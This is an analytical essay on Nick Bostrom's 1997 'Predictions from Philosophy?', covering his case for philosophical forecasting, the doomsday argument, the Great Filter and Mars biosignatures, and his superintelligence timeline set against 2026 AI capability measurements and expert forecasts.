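# Nick Bostrom's "Predictions from Philosophy?" (1997) and the call to study the long-term future

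## The essay and its argument that philosophers should make predictions

*Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful", is an essay by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom. He put it on the web on 9 April 1997, while he was a doctoral student at the London School of Economics (LSE), and modified it on 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998. In it he proposes "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He thinks philosophers should help work out what technology will do to humanity over the coming decades and in the much longer run.

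The essay has seven parts. The first, on the polymath, makes the case for the new discipline. The next five give examples of the work it would do on the doomsday argument, the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations), superintelligence, uploading and cosmology, and the values of advanced civilizations. Bostrom warns that he will not go deeply into any of these examples. The last part describes transhumanism, a movement to which he belonged.

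The text on Bostrom's website today is the 1998 revision, so it is hard to tell which passages his first readers saw. His mailing-list message *The Doomsday argument* (1997), sent on 13 July, begins its summary of that argument with the essay's wording, and another from 22 July refers to a section of the essay on values. Both passages therefore probably existed by July. The part on transhumanism mentions a conference held that summer, so at least some of it was written after April.

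### Bostrom and the transhumanists

Bostrom was 24 when the essay appeared, and he had been training himself for the kind of work he proposes in it. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree from Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, a master's from Stockholm in philosophy and physics, and a thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London, all from 1996, the year he started at the LSE, or earlier. His doctoral work there centred on the doomsday argument. According to Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), it baffled his advisers, who mostly left him alone.

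Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957, but the movement that Bostrom joined was much younger. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in California in 1992. ("Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy.) The institute held conferences and, more importantly, ran the Extropians mailing list, where people argued about life extension, freezing the dead for later revival, machine intelligence and molecular machines. The early group leaned strongly libertarian. Bostrom admits that the quality of the postings varied a good deal, but says the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

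He came across the list in 1996 and became an active member. The essay's acknowledgements suggest how he was placed at the time: they thank Extropians such as Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg alongside the LSE philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Colin Howson. With the philosopher David Pearce he also founded the World Transhumanist Association, which he hoped would be more respectable academically than the existing groups. (The essay gives the year as 1997, his later history as early 1998.)

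In the essay, Bostrom describes transhumanists as tolerant people who claim a right to change themselves and have no wish to force technology on anyone else. He also attributes to the movement a factual belief he calls the Technology Postulate. It holds that, if civilization survives, several of six things will become feasible within 70 years: building minds greater than our own, living without dying of old age, being happy all the time, moving into virtual worlds as uploads, beginning to settle the galaxy, and developing nanotechnology in the strong sense of machines that build things atom by atom. Bostrom's message to the list of 18 August 1997 goes further and defines transhumanism by its forecast alone, as the doctrine that new technologies will soon make the world "extremely different". This definition made it very important to him whether anyone could forecast such changes.

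### The case for a polymath

Bostrom argues that science and technology are advancing so fast that people will soon face decisions that depend on large factual questions about technology. He writes that scientific knowledge has doubled every 10 to 20 years since the Second World War, and that processor speed doubles about every 18 months. The questions include whether self-copying machines could wreck the biosphere, and what goals machines would have if they came to outthink people. Nobody can answer these questions from within one science. Specialists see that most of the problem lies outside their subject and do not take it up, so it is left to politicians and the popular press, or ignored.

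Bostrom argues that politicians cannot just ask the right experts, because somebody has to judge which findings bear on the problem and how much weight to give each. Neither an expert who knows only one part of the problem nor a minister who knows none of it can do that. The task requires someone who knows at least the basic principles of every science involved, whom Bostrom calls a polymath or "generalised scientist".

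Bostrom argues that people will act on guesses about the long-term future whether or not they notice, and that one way to form a guess is to become informed and argue. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know a better way, or who thinks we should not even try to argue rationally about these matters. The claim that nothing at all can be known about them is also a philosophical thesis that needs an argument, a point he makes about superintelligence in particular.

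That gets us to polymaths. To get from there to philosophers Bostrom offers three considerations.

One of Bostrom's arguments is historical. Philosophers have long been free to study whatever interested them, and many philosophers believe this freedom allowed one science after another to develop within philosophy before becoming a separate discipline. A discipline of "technological prediction", as he provisionally calls it, could start the same way. He says that if universities have room for a philosophy of religion and a philosophy of art, they can hardly reject this one as too subjective.

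Bostrom also thinks that philosophers' training in analysing arguments and clarifying concepts is a uniquely suitable foundation for the scientific knowledge the work requires. He concedes that a philosopher who doesn't understand how science works in practice will have to learn.

Finally, Bostrom finds to his own surprise that some classical problems of philosophy seem to bear on what will happen. His first case is the doomsday argument, which reasons from one's place in the order of human births to a higher probability that humanity will end soon. A simpler case concerns uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. Whether a person survives if the scan destroys the brain is a question of personal identity, a subject philosophers have discussed for centuries. They have asked for nearly as long what sort of thing can be conscious. Bostrom argues that if humans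 can solve these problems by thinking hard enough, educated opinion will tend towards the solutions. Opinion will then affect what people do. Those who think that uploading kills them will refuse it, and those who think that computers cannot be conscious will resist handing the world over to them. So a philosopher who finds the right theory of personal identity has also learned something about whether our descendants will live in computers.

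### Advice for people with different goals

Scholars who predict humanity's future will be tempted to prescribe it as well. Bostrom tries to keep prediction and prescription apart by making all advice conditional. Instead of saying "You should do X", the polymath says that X is the most efficient action if you want A, and that Y is if you want B. These are factual claims, and whether they are true doesn't depend on the speaker's values. They should also specify who is to act. Bostrom complains that political argument suffers because people confuse what you should do, what your interest group should do and what your country should do, when a good policy for one may be useless to another.

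Bostrom also offers what he calls a guess, that much of the understanding we need is the same whichever long-term goals we adopt. This is plausible for some of his questions. Someone who wants to settle the galaxy with self-replicating machines and someone who wants to ban them have equal reason to ask whether such machines are physically possible. Bostrom also allows that a person who favoured a century-long ban on new technology, for good reasons, could still count as a transhumanist.

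This conditional form has limits, though. Which action is "most efficient" depends on what one gives up by taking it, and what counts as a loss depends on what else one cares about, so "if you want A" has to include a long list of other wants. Someone must also decide which goals to write conditionals for. Bostrom breaks his own rule near the end of the essay, where he suggests, without an "if", that the best thing his readers could do for the world may be to make their work serve transhumanist goals.

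### Can anyone know enough?

Bostrom himself raises the most obvious objection, that the time when a genius could master all the sciences is long gone and that amateurs cannot advance theoretical physics. He agrees. The polymath needs only enough of each science to see what its results imply for a problem that crosses several, not enough to replace specialists or advance their subjects. Polymaths can also divide the work, mostly by problem rather than by subject.

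This is fair, but philosophers would need to know a lot of science. When Bostrom discusses how likely life is to evolve into something like us, he brings in oxygen levels before the Cambrian period and the step from simple cells to complex ones, and remarks that a philosopher would have to learn a great deal about such matters before holding an informed opinion. Every other problem in the essay requires similar study, so the division of labour looks necessary.

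A team of specialists is a rival solution, which Bostrom does not examine. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which began work in 1988, uses large numbers of specialists to bring together the findings of many sciences for governments. It has shown that a group can build a usable overview even if no member understands all of it. But such a team needs a question that someone has already framed and research to assess, and in 1997 most of Bostrom's questions had been neither framed nor researched. Polymaths may therefore be best suited to the beginning, before a field has specialists.

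### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Karl Popper had already raised a deeper objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that we cannot predict the future course of history, at least so far as new knowledge shapes it. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict that growth by rational methods, because to predict tomorrow's discovery in any detail is to make it today. Bostrom's programme seems especially vulnerable to this objection, since he wants to forecast the parts of the future that depend most on discoveries nobody has yet made.

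Bostrom does not discuss Popper in the essay, but he describes a method that avoids part of Popper's argument. The engineer Eric Drexler had been studying machines that nobody can yet build but that are consistent with physical law and the known properties of materials. He named this work "theoretical applied science", or exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer asks only whether known physics allows the finished machine, and doesn't need to know how future engineers will build it. If physics allows it, he has learned something about the future without having made the discovery that building the machine will require.

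Bostrom (2009) later built on this in *The Future of Humanity* with a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that if research and development do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. We could then predict that a capability will eventually arrive, even though it may be quite unpredictable which laboratory will get there first and by what route. He compares this to a journey in which we can't tell where a traveller will be after an hour but can be confident that she will have reached her destination after five. He also denies that forecasting has to yield one definite story. He writes that we are somewhere in the "vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue. Ruling out a single scenario counts as some degree of predictability, as does having grounds to prefer one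 set of probabilities to another.

I think much of Popper's argument survives when the question is what people will do with the things they build, rather than what they could build.

Bostrom concedes in the same paper that the uses of a new capability are often hard to foresee, and its timing depends on the research choices that Popper thought unpredictable. Experts can also disagree about what is physically possible, and a polymath who relies on exploratory engineering then has to take a side. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, held that non-biological machines of Drexler's kind are impossible. Bostrom replied in his history of transhumanism that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning.

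### The record of long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts of ten years or more for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to see how they had turned out. He concluded that we can learn very little from them. Some were precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Others were too vague to mark right or wrong, such as the 1964 forecast that automation would by 2000 have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Forecasters seldom said how confident they were. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, so a good score might only mean that the questions were easy.

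The Technology Postulate has the same problem. Bostrom says it can be tested, most simply by waiting 70 years. But he requires only that "several" of six things be "technologically feasible", and he gives no probability, so people could still disagree in the 2060s about whether he was right. His forecast of superintelligence is easier to test because it includes a probability and a date.

Stronger evidence comes from a set of old forecasts that reached their end date in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers of 13 forecasters from 1988 and 34 from 1997, the year of Bostrom's essay. Both groups had estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group had done the same for changes to particular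 borders. Each score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a perfect score is 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within chance. Errors grew with the forecast's time horizon in both cases, about two and a half times as fast for borders. So some foresight at 25 years is possible on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about generalizing this result, because the samples were small and they had picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance.

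In 1997 they also asked about a risk closer to Bostrom's concerns, the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Proliferation specialists put the risk over 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used nuclear weapons in combat in that time, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used them in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse. For the coming century the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%. A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of who is right about events that have never or hardly ever happened, and most of the events in Bostrom's essay have never happened.

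Argument also doesn't reliably lead people to agree on such questions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong forecasting record) discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence, and neither group substantially changed the other's views.

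### Why philosophers and not other generalists?

If the world does need polymaths, Bostrom's historical point suggests that philosophy departments may be a good place for them, but a physicist with odd interests could work there too. Bostrom gives no evidence for his point about training, and if a philosopher can pick up the science, a scientist can presumably pick up the conceptual analysis. The essay's own examples also fit his case poorly. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument, exploratory engineering came from an engineer, and the story Bostrom retells about simulated beings who escape into their programmer's world came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Philosophers, including John Leslie, did much to develop and test these ideas, which is a real contribution but a narrower one than Bostrom claims for them.

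That leaves the classical problems, where philosophers do have knowledge that other generalists lack. But a correct theory of personal identity is not enough for the uploading example. People act on what they believe, and a false theory that everybody accepted would deter them from uploading just as well. Over a few decades, an opinion pollster might predict the uptake of uploading better than a metaphysician could. The philosopher has an advantage only if opinion eventually settles on the truth, which Bostrom assumes. In a footnote, he calls the favoured view of personal identity controversial.

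Bostrom was later open to hiring non-philosophers at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005. He told the journalist Tom Ough that he looked for brainpower and "some kind of polymathy". In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) says the early recruits included Anders Sandberg, whose doctorate was in computational neuroscience; Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had turned to philosophy; and Drexler.

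## The doomsday argument and the Great Filter

The essay's first two examples are attempts to learn about human survival from very little evidence. One starts from the number of people born before us, and the other from the fact that nobody has seen any aliens. Bostrom notes that the two lines of reasoning are wholly different but have led people to the same gloomy conclusion.

### From urns to birth ranks

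Bostrom introduces the doomsday argument with two urns. One contains ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of this was 1 in 10 if the urn holds ten balls and 1 in a million if it holds a million, so the draw is 100,000 times more probable if the urn is the small one. By Bayes' theorem, you multiply your odds by that ratio. If you started at fifty-fifty, the probability that the left urn is the small one is now 0.99999.

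In the doomsday argument, the balls are people, numbered in order of birth. Your number is about 60 billion. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion. If you can treat yourself as a random draw from all of them, your chance of having that number was 1 in 100 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 100 trillion on the second, which is 1,000 times smaller.

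The essay gives no starting probability for the smaller total. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, uses 5% for a pair of totals that also differ by a factor of 1,000. With that figure the calculation is:

P(100 billion | rank) = (0.05 × 1/10¹¹) / (0.05 × 1/10¹¹ + 0.95 × 1/10¹⁴) ≈ 0.98

So someone who thought an early end unlikely should now think it almost certain. In reality there are many more than two possible totals, but including the others doesn't remove the effect, since smaller totals always become more probable relative to larger ones.

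How long the remaining 40 billion births would take depends on population size and lifespan. If world population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be about 150 million births a year, and the 40 billion would take less than 270 years. If the population shrank or people lived much longer, the same number of births could take far more time.

Many people object that any particular rank is improbable. Somebody has to be number 60 billion, and that person will always be able to marvel at it. Bostrom replies that the argument depends only on how much more improbable the rank is on one hypothesis than on the other. The answer is still 98% if you use only the fact that you are among the first 100 billion people, which was certain if the total is 100 billion and had a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is 100 trillion.

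In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, a preliminary paper to which the essay refers, Bostrom (1996) supports the shift with a thought experiment from Leslie in which you wake in a sealed room with no idea of your birth rank. If you learned that it was 5 trillion, you would know that the smaller total was wrong. Learning that it was below 100 billion must therefore make the smaller total more probable, because it would be inconsistent to hold that news of your rank could lower a probability but never raise it. None of us has actually forgotten which century we live in, but Bostrom thinks this makes no difference, because we still have to take the evidence fully into account, whenever we got it.

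### Who belongs in the count?

It is hard to deny that rank matters in the sealed room, but outside it, it is less clear that we can treat ourselves as random draws, or what we would be drawn from. The doomsday argument needs a reference class, which is the set of observers among whom one reasons as if one were a random member.

In a note to the essay, Bostrom suggests that the class might include our biological or electronic successors, such as computers with superhuman intelligence. We might want to include them if we would not consider being replaced by them a doomsday in any interesting sense. The prediction depends on this choice. A low total is compatible with trillions of intelligent machines coming after us if only humans count, but if the machines count too, our early rank is also evidence against that future.

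Some reference classes are clearly wrong. Bostrom points out in the preliminary paper that you can't learn how many oaks there will be by counting yourself among the "oaks-or-humans", since you could not have turned out to be an oak. You also can't use the class of everyone born on your birthday or later, because your rank in it is bound to be low and so you can't infer anything from it.

That still leaves many possible reference classes. The class might contain every conscious being, only those able to understand the doomsday argument, or only those who actually think about it. If it contains only the last group, the right conclusion might be that people will lose interest in the argument. Bostrom wondered whether there was a correct class at all. This is a serious problem for an argument meant to show that philosophy can make predictions, because the same arithmetic can predict human extinction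 or a loss of interest in the argument, depending on the class chosen.

### The self-indication assumption

In 1992 the philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed a way to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion. He used an idea that Bostrom later named the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Intuitively, if more people will ever live, you had more chances to be born.

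The larger of the two totals above has 1,000 times as many slots. You therefore multiply its odds by 1,000 before you consider your rank, then divide them by 1,000 when you take your rank into account.

| Evidence taken into account | Total of 100 billion | Total of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 5% | 95% |
| Birth rank only | 98% | 2% |
| Own existence only | 0.005% | 99.995% |
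| Both | 5% | 95% |

The two effects cancel exactly, whatever the starting probabilities. Anyone who accepts the assumption can therefore agree with everything Leslie says about birth ranks without changing their estimate of humanity's chances of survival.

Bostrom thinks the assumption's other consequences are too implausible to accept. In *Anthropic Bias* he imagines that physicists in 2100 have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which the evidence supports equally. In both, the universe is finite, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because our existence makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely than the other. The doomsday argument's shift toward fewer observers doesn't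 cancel this one, because we don't know our rank among all the observers in the universe. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, provided we gave that any chance to begin with.

These are good objections, but people who reject the assumption can be presumptuous too. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, changes the example so that both theories put the Earth at the centre of the universe and differ only in how many observers live elsewhere. If we are random draws from all observers, we were far less likely to find ourselves at the centre of the more crowded universe, so we should bet on the emptier one at odds of a trillion to one, again without doing the experiment.

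### What became of the argument

In the essay, Bostrom says he used to think that the doomsday argument was flawed and that he could explain why, but is "not so certain anymore". The preliminary paper concludes that the argument had so far withstood every attempt to refute it. Bostrom also had a personal stake in the argument, since transhumanists hoped for an immense posthuman future. In July 1997 he told the Extropians that it might refute the core of their world-view.

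Bostrom had changed his mind by the time he finished his doctorate. His thesis, *Observational selection effects and probability* (Bostrom, 2000), revises the rule that one should reason as a random observer so that it no longer supports the doomsday argument. In the book based on it, he writes that the argument "ultimately fails". His solution replaces observers with "observer-moments", or stretches of an observer's experience, and allows different moments to have different reference classes. We can then exclude from our class people who live trillions of births from now in very different circumstances. If we do, our early birth rank is no longer surprising.

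This avoids the conclusion without disproving it, because someone who chooses the wide class still gets 98%. The physicist Ken Olum preferred the self-indication assumption, which he defended in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) answered that one can consistently reject both the assumption and the doomsday argument. Matthew Adelstein (2024) denies this in *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed*, arguing that every alternative leads back to the doomsday conclusion or to something stranger.

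The dispute was still going on in 2026. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep the doomsday shift. They ask how probable it is that a person with exactly your memories exists and is the one picked at random from everybody. Your memories include your birth rank, so you could occur at only one place in the sequence. A larger total number of people therefore gives you no extra chances to exist, but it does make you less likely to be picked. They describe this penalty as modest, but it is a factor of 1,000 between totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion.

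Brewer and colleagues also think the reference class problem is only apparent. One can run the calculation for *Homo sapiens* and again for the genus *Homo*, and each result is a forecast for its own group. If they are right, nobody has to choose between the forecasts in Bostrom's note. One would apply to humans and the other to humans and machines together, and both would be gloomy.

Another difficulty with the self-indication assumption, as *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out, is that it leads us to expect a universe crowded with civilizations, and we can't see any.

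### The Great Filter

The essay's second example is the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where all the aliens were. Bostrom cites estimates of about 10¹⁰ habitable planets in our galaxy and 10²⁰ in the visible universe. Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever step or steps stop nearly all of these planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space.

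The essay sets out four assumptions on which we should expect company if life starts easily:

1. Primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into beings with technology like ours.
2. A civilization at our level that prospers for a few hundred more years will probably learn to build von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that make copies of themselves from materials they find.
3. A civilization with such probes can colonize space cheaply, and there is a significant chance that it will.
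4. We would notice if a wave of colonization passed the Earth.

Suppose we found that life had begun independently on Mars. Two beginnings in one solar system would suggest that life starts easily and has done so on a vast number of planets. If all four assumptions were true, we would almost certainly have noticed a colonization wave. We haven't, so Bostrom concludes that the probability that at least one assumption is false would be more than 99%.

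If the first one fails, the filter lies in our evolutionary past and we have already passed it. If the second fails, civilizations like ours usually perish or stall before they can build the probes. Bostrom suggests that machines that build things atom by atom would make the probes possible, but could also be so dangerous that practically every civilization that invents them destroys itself.

Bostrom finds it hard to put the whole filter in the third assumption, because only one civilization, or one nation within it, would need to launch a single probe. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008) estimates that the probe's descendants, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, could cover the galaxy in a couple of million years. Billions of civilizations would all have had to choose not to launch a probe, which is "extraordinary" unless advanced civilizations converge on the same choices. On the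 fourth assumption, visitors who wanted to hide might be able to, but Bostrom doubts that this has happened.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In the 2008 article, Bostrom hopes that we find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands" on Mars, though most people would be delighted by fossils. If life began there independently, the origin of life is not the great obstacle, and the filter is more likely to be ahead of us.

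Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 20% chance that it is a later step in evolution, and a 20% chance that it is still to come. Finding life on Mars that arose independently would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter is still to come to 50%. A fossil animal would be worse news than a fossil microbe, because it would also rule out many of the later steps as the filter.

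A filter ahead of us would have to stop nearly every civilization. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, because some civilizations would escape them by luck. A better candidate is a technology that almost every civilization discovers and that destroys nearly all of them.

The self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument but leads to another reason to expect doom. Katja Grace (2010), in *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, pointed out that many more planets reach our stage if the filter comes late than if it comes early. Under the assumption, the existence of beings like us therefore favours a late filter.

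### Was the step from ape to human easy?

Bostrom also tries to narrow down where in the past the filter could be. He argues that humanoid apes are likely to evolve into humans, because on Earth this took only about two million years. If the step were very improbable, it would probably have taken much longer. He admits the argument is not watertight and refers readers to a 1983 paper by Brandon Carter.

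Carter argued that when a hard step must finish before a deadline, such as the time when the Sun makes a planet uninhabitable, observers can't tell from its timing how hard it was. For example, one step might take ten billion years on average and another ten trillion, with only a billion years available for each. Both would usually fail, but on the rare planets where they succeed, both take about half a billion years on average, because slower cases never finish. Observers exist only where every necessary step succeeded, so they would see similar timing for both steps.

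They can't easily tell hard steps from easy ones either. Brewer and colleagues discuss a formula of this kind for the origin of life, which they assume happened half a billion years after the Earth formed. Under this formula, the best-fitting rate is only about three times as well supported as an arbitrarily low one, even though half a billion years seems quick for a planet 4.5 billion years old.

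Two million years is much shorter, so Bostrom's case is stronger. If humanoid apes could have taken up to a billion years to become human, the same formula gives odds of about 180 to 1 in favour of the best-fitting rate over an arbitrarily low one. But the relevant deadline may be much closer than the death of the Sun. If such apes usually die out or become something else within five million years, any that become human must do so quickly, so the speed is almost no evidence that the step was easy. Bostrom's inference depends on how long the opportunity would have lasted, which the essay doesn't discuss. In 2008 Bostrom still used the speed of the change to call this step a relatively weak candidate for the filter.

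He had better candidates by then. He looked for steps that happened only once and took a long time even after their prerequisites were in place. Flight and sight evolved several times, so he ruled them out. Complex cells with a nucleus appeared only once, as far as we know, and only after simple cells had existed for some 1.8 billion years. By Carter's argument, that long wait may help identify a hard step, but it can't show whether the odds were one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

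### Is the silence surprising at all?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, three early recruits to Bostrom's institute, later argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the apparent absence of alien civilizations needs little explanation. They attributed the paradox to the habit of multiplying single best guesses for the chance of each step from star to civilization.

They give a simple example with nine steps and 100 billion stars. If the chance of each step is exactly 0.1, we should expect 100 civilizations in the galaxy, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. Suppose instead that we don't know the chances, and that each could be anything from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability. The average chance is still 0.1, and the expected number of civilizations is still 100. But the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make the product tiny.

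Our real uncertainty is much greater than that, especially about how life begins, where estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. After accounting for this uncertainty and for the absence of any sign of other civilizations, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%.

This removes most of the reason to suppose that something destroys civilizations. But it relies on taking very low chances of life seriously, which someone with good evidence that life starts easily could not do. Life that arose independently on Mars would be such evidence, so their reply does not remove Bostrom's worry about finding it.

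### The evidence from Mars

When Bostrom first wrote the essay, this discovery seemed to have happened. In August 1996 NASA scientists announced possible traces of life in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. They pointed to organic molecules, grains of magnetite and tiny shapes that looked like bacteria. In the 1998 revision, Bostrom reported that scientists were divided. Most have since rejected the claim, because ordinary chemistry can account for each of these features. Steele and colleagues (2022), for example, found that reactions between water and rock had produced organic molecules in the meteorite.

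The best candidate now is a mudstone that the Perseverance rover drilled in 2024 in an ancient river valley at Jezero crater. In *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, Hurowitz and colleagues (2025) reported organic carbon in the rock alongside small spots rich in iron phosphate and iron sulphide. On Earth, microbes often leave such minerals behind when they feed on organic matter in mud. Chemistry without life can make them too, though some of the known routes need heat, and the rock shows no sign of heating. NASA calls the find a potential biosignature, meaning it might have a biological origin but needs more study.

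In February 2026 Pavlov and colleagues added weaker evidence from another site. They argued that known non-biological sources could not fully explain the quantity of long-chain organic molecules that the Curiosity rover had found in a mudstone in Gale crater.

Neither find proves that Mars had life, and Bostrom's argument also requires that Martian life began independently of life on Earth. ALH84001 is itself a rock that travelled from Mars to Earth, and microbes might have made the same journey. If life began once and spread from one planet to the other, we could not learn from Mars how easily life begins. To tell whether it began separately, biologists would want to compare the basic chemistry of Martian organisms with ours, but mineral spots in a rock billions of years old may not preserve enough of it.

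## Superintelligence and the values that would shape the future

The doomsday argument and the Great Filter concern whether humanity will survive. Bostrom thinks that if it does, what the future is like will depend largely on machines more intelligent than humans, and on what the most powerful agents want once such machines exist.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including science, wisdom and social skill. He thinks there is a "more than 50% chance" that someone will create one within 40 years, "possibly much sooner". The 40 years end in 2037, or in 2038 if he wrote the sentence for the last revision.

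### How Bostrom arrived at a date

Bostrom gives his reasoning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), starting with hardware. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, each of about 5 bits. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom thinks the true figure can't be much higher but could be much lower, because many neurons seem to duplicate each other's work. Hans Moravec had estimated how much computing a robot needs to do the job of the human retina and scaled this up to the whole brain, getting 10¹⁴ operations a second.

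The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the higher one in 2018, so both forecasts came true.

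Bostrom expected researchers to develop the software by working out the brain's basic principles and copying them. He thought there might not be many to find, because the cortex seems to be a general-purpose learner. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. Researchers might therefore need only a few learning rules and a rough initial layout, and the machine could learn the rest as a child does. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012.

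Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level machines. Faster chips would speed up their thinking, one machine could copy another's skills without repeating the training, and the machines would help design their successors.

Bostrom described all this as the case for superintelligence in the first third of the century, or by 2033. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had not meant to deny that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. That estimate is compatible with the essay, which allows four or five more years, but he had probably become less confident.

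The essay also reports that the builders of an American robot called Cog hoped it would soon match the non-linguistic behaviour of a two-year-old. In Japan, Hugo de Garis's CAM-Brain project aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Bostrom doesn't endorse either timeline, but he cites such projects as signs that "the pursuit is closing in".

### The route that worked

Bostrom had little hope for backpropagation, the algorithm that developers now use to train nearly all leading AI systems. The algorithm calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Bostrom wrote that it worked fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. He also doubted that anyone could supply the detailed corrections it needs, except for narrow tasks.

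Language models avoid the second problem because ordinary text contains the corrections. The model predicts the next word, and the actual next word shows how wrong the prediction was. Scale also turned out to be less of an obstacle. Developers now train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections, and they did not have to learn how the cortex works first.

Bostrom was right that large networks that learn for themselves, running on much faster hardware, would do better than systems whose facts people typed in by hand. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000), he also allowed that methods nobody had yet thought of might work sooner. His forecast could therefore still come true through a different method, but it now gets almost no support from his estimate of when neuroscience would be ready.

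### The forecast in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long skilled people need for them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months. In its update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities AI research depends on were also becoming harder to measure.

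Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also requires wisdom, and models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for a lower bar than superintelligence: affordable AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. These figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, far below Bostrom's figure for superintelligence.

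The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, models would complete software tasks 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

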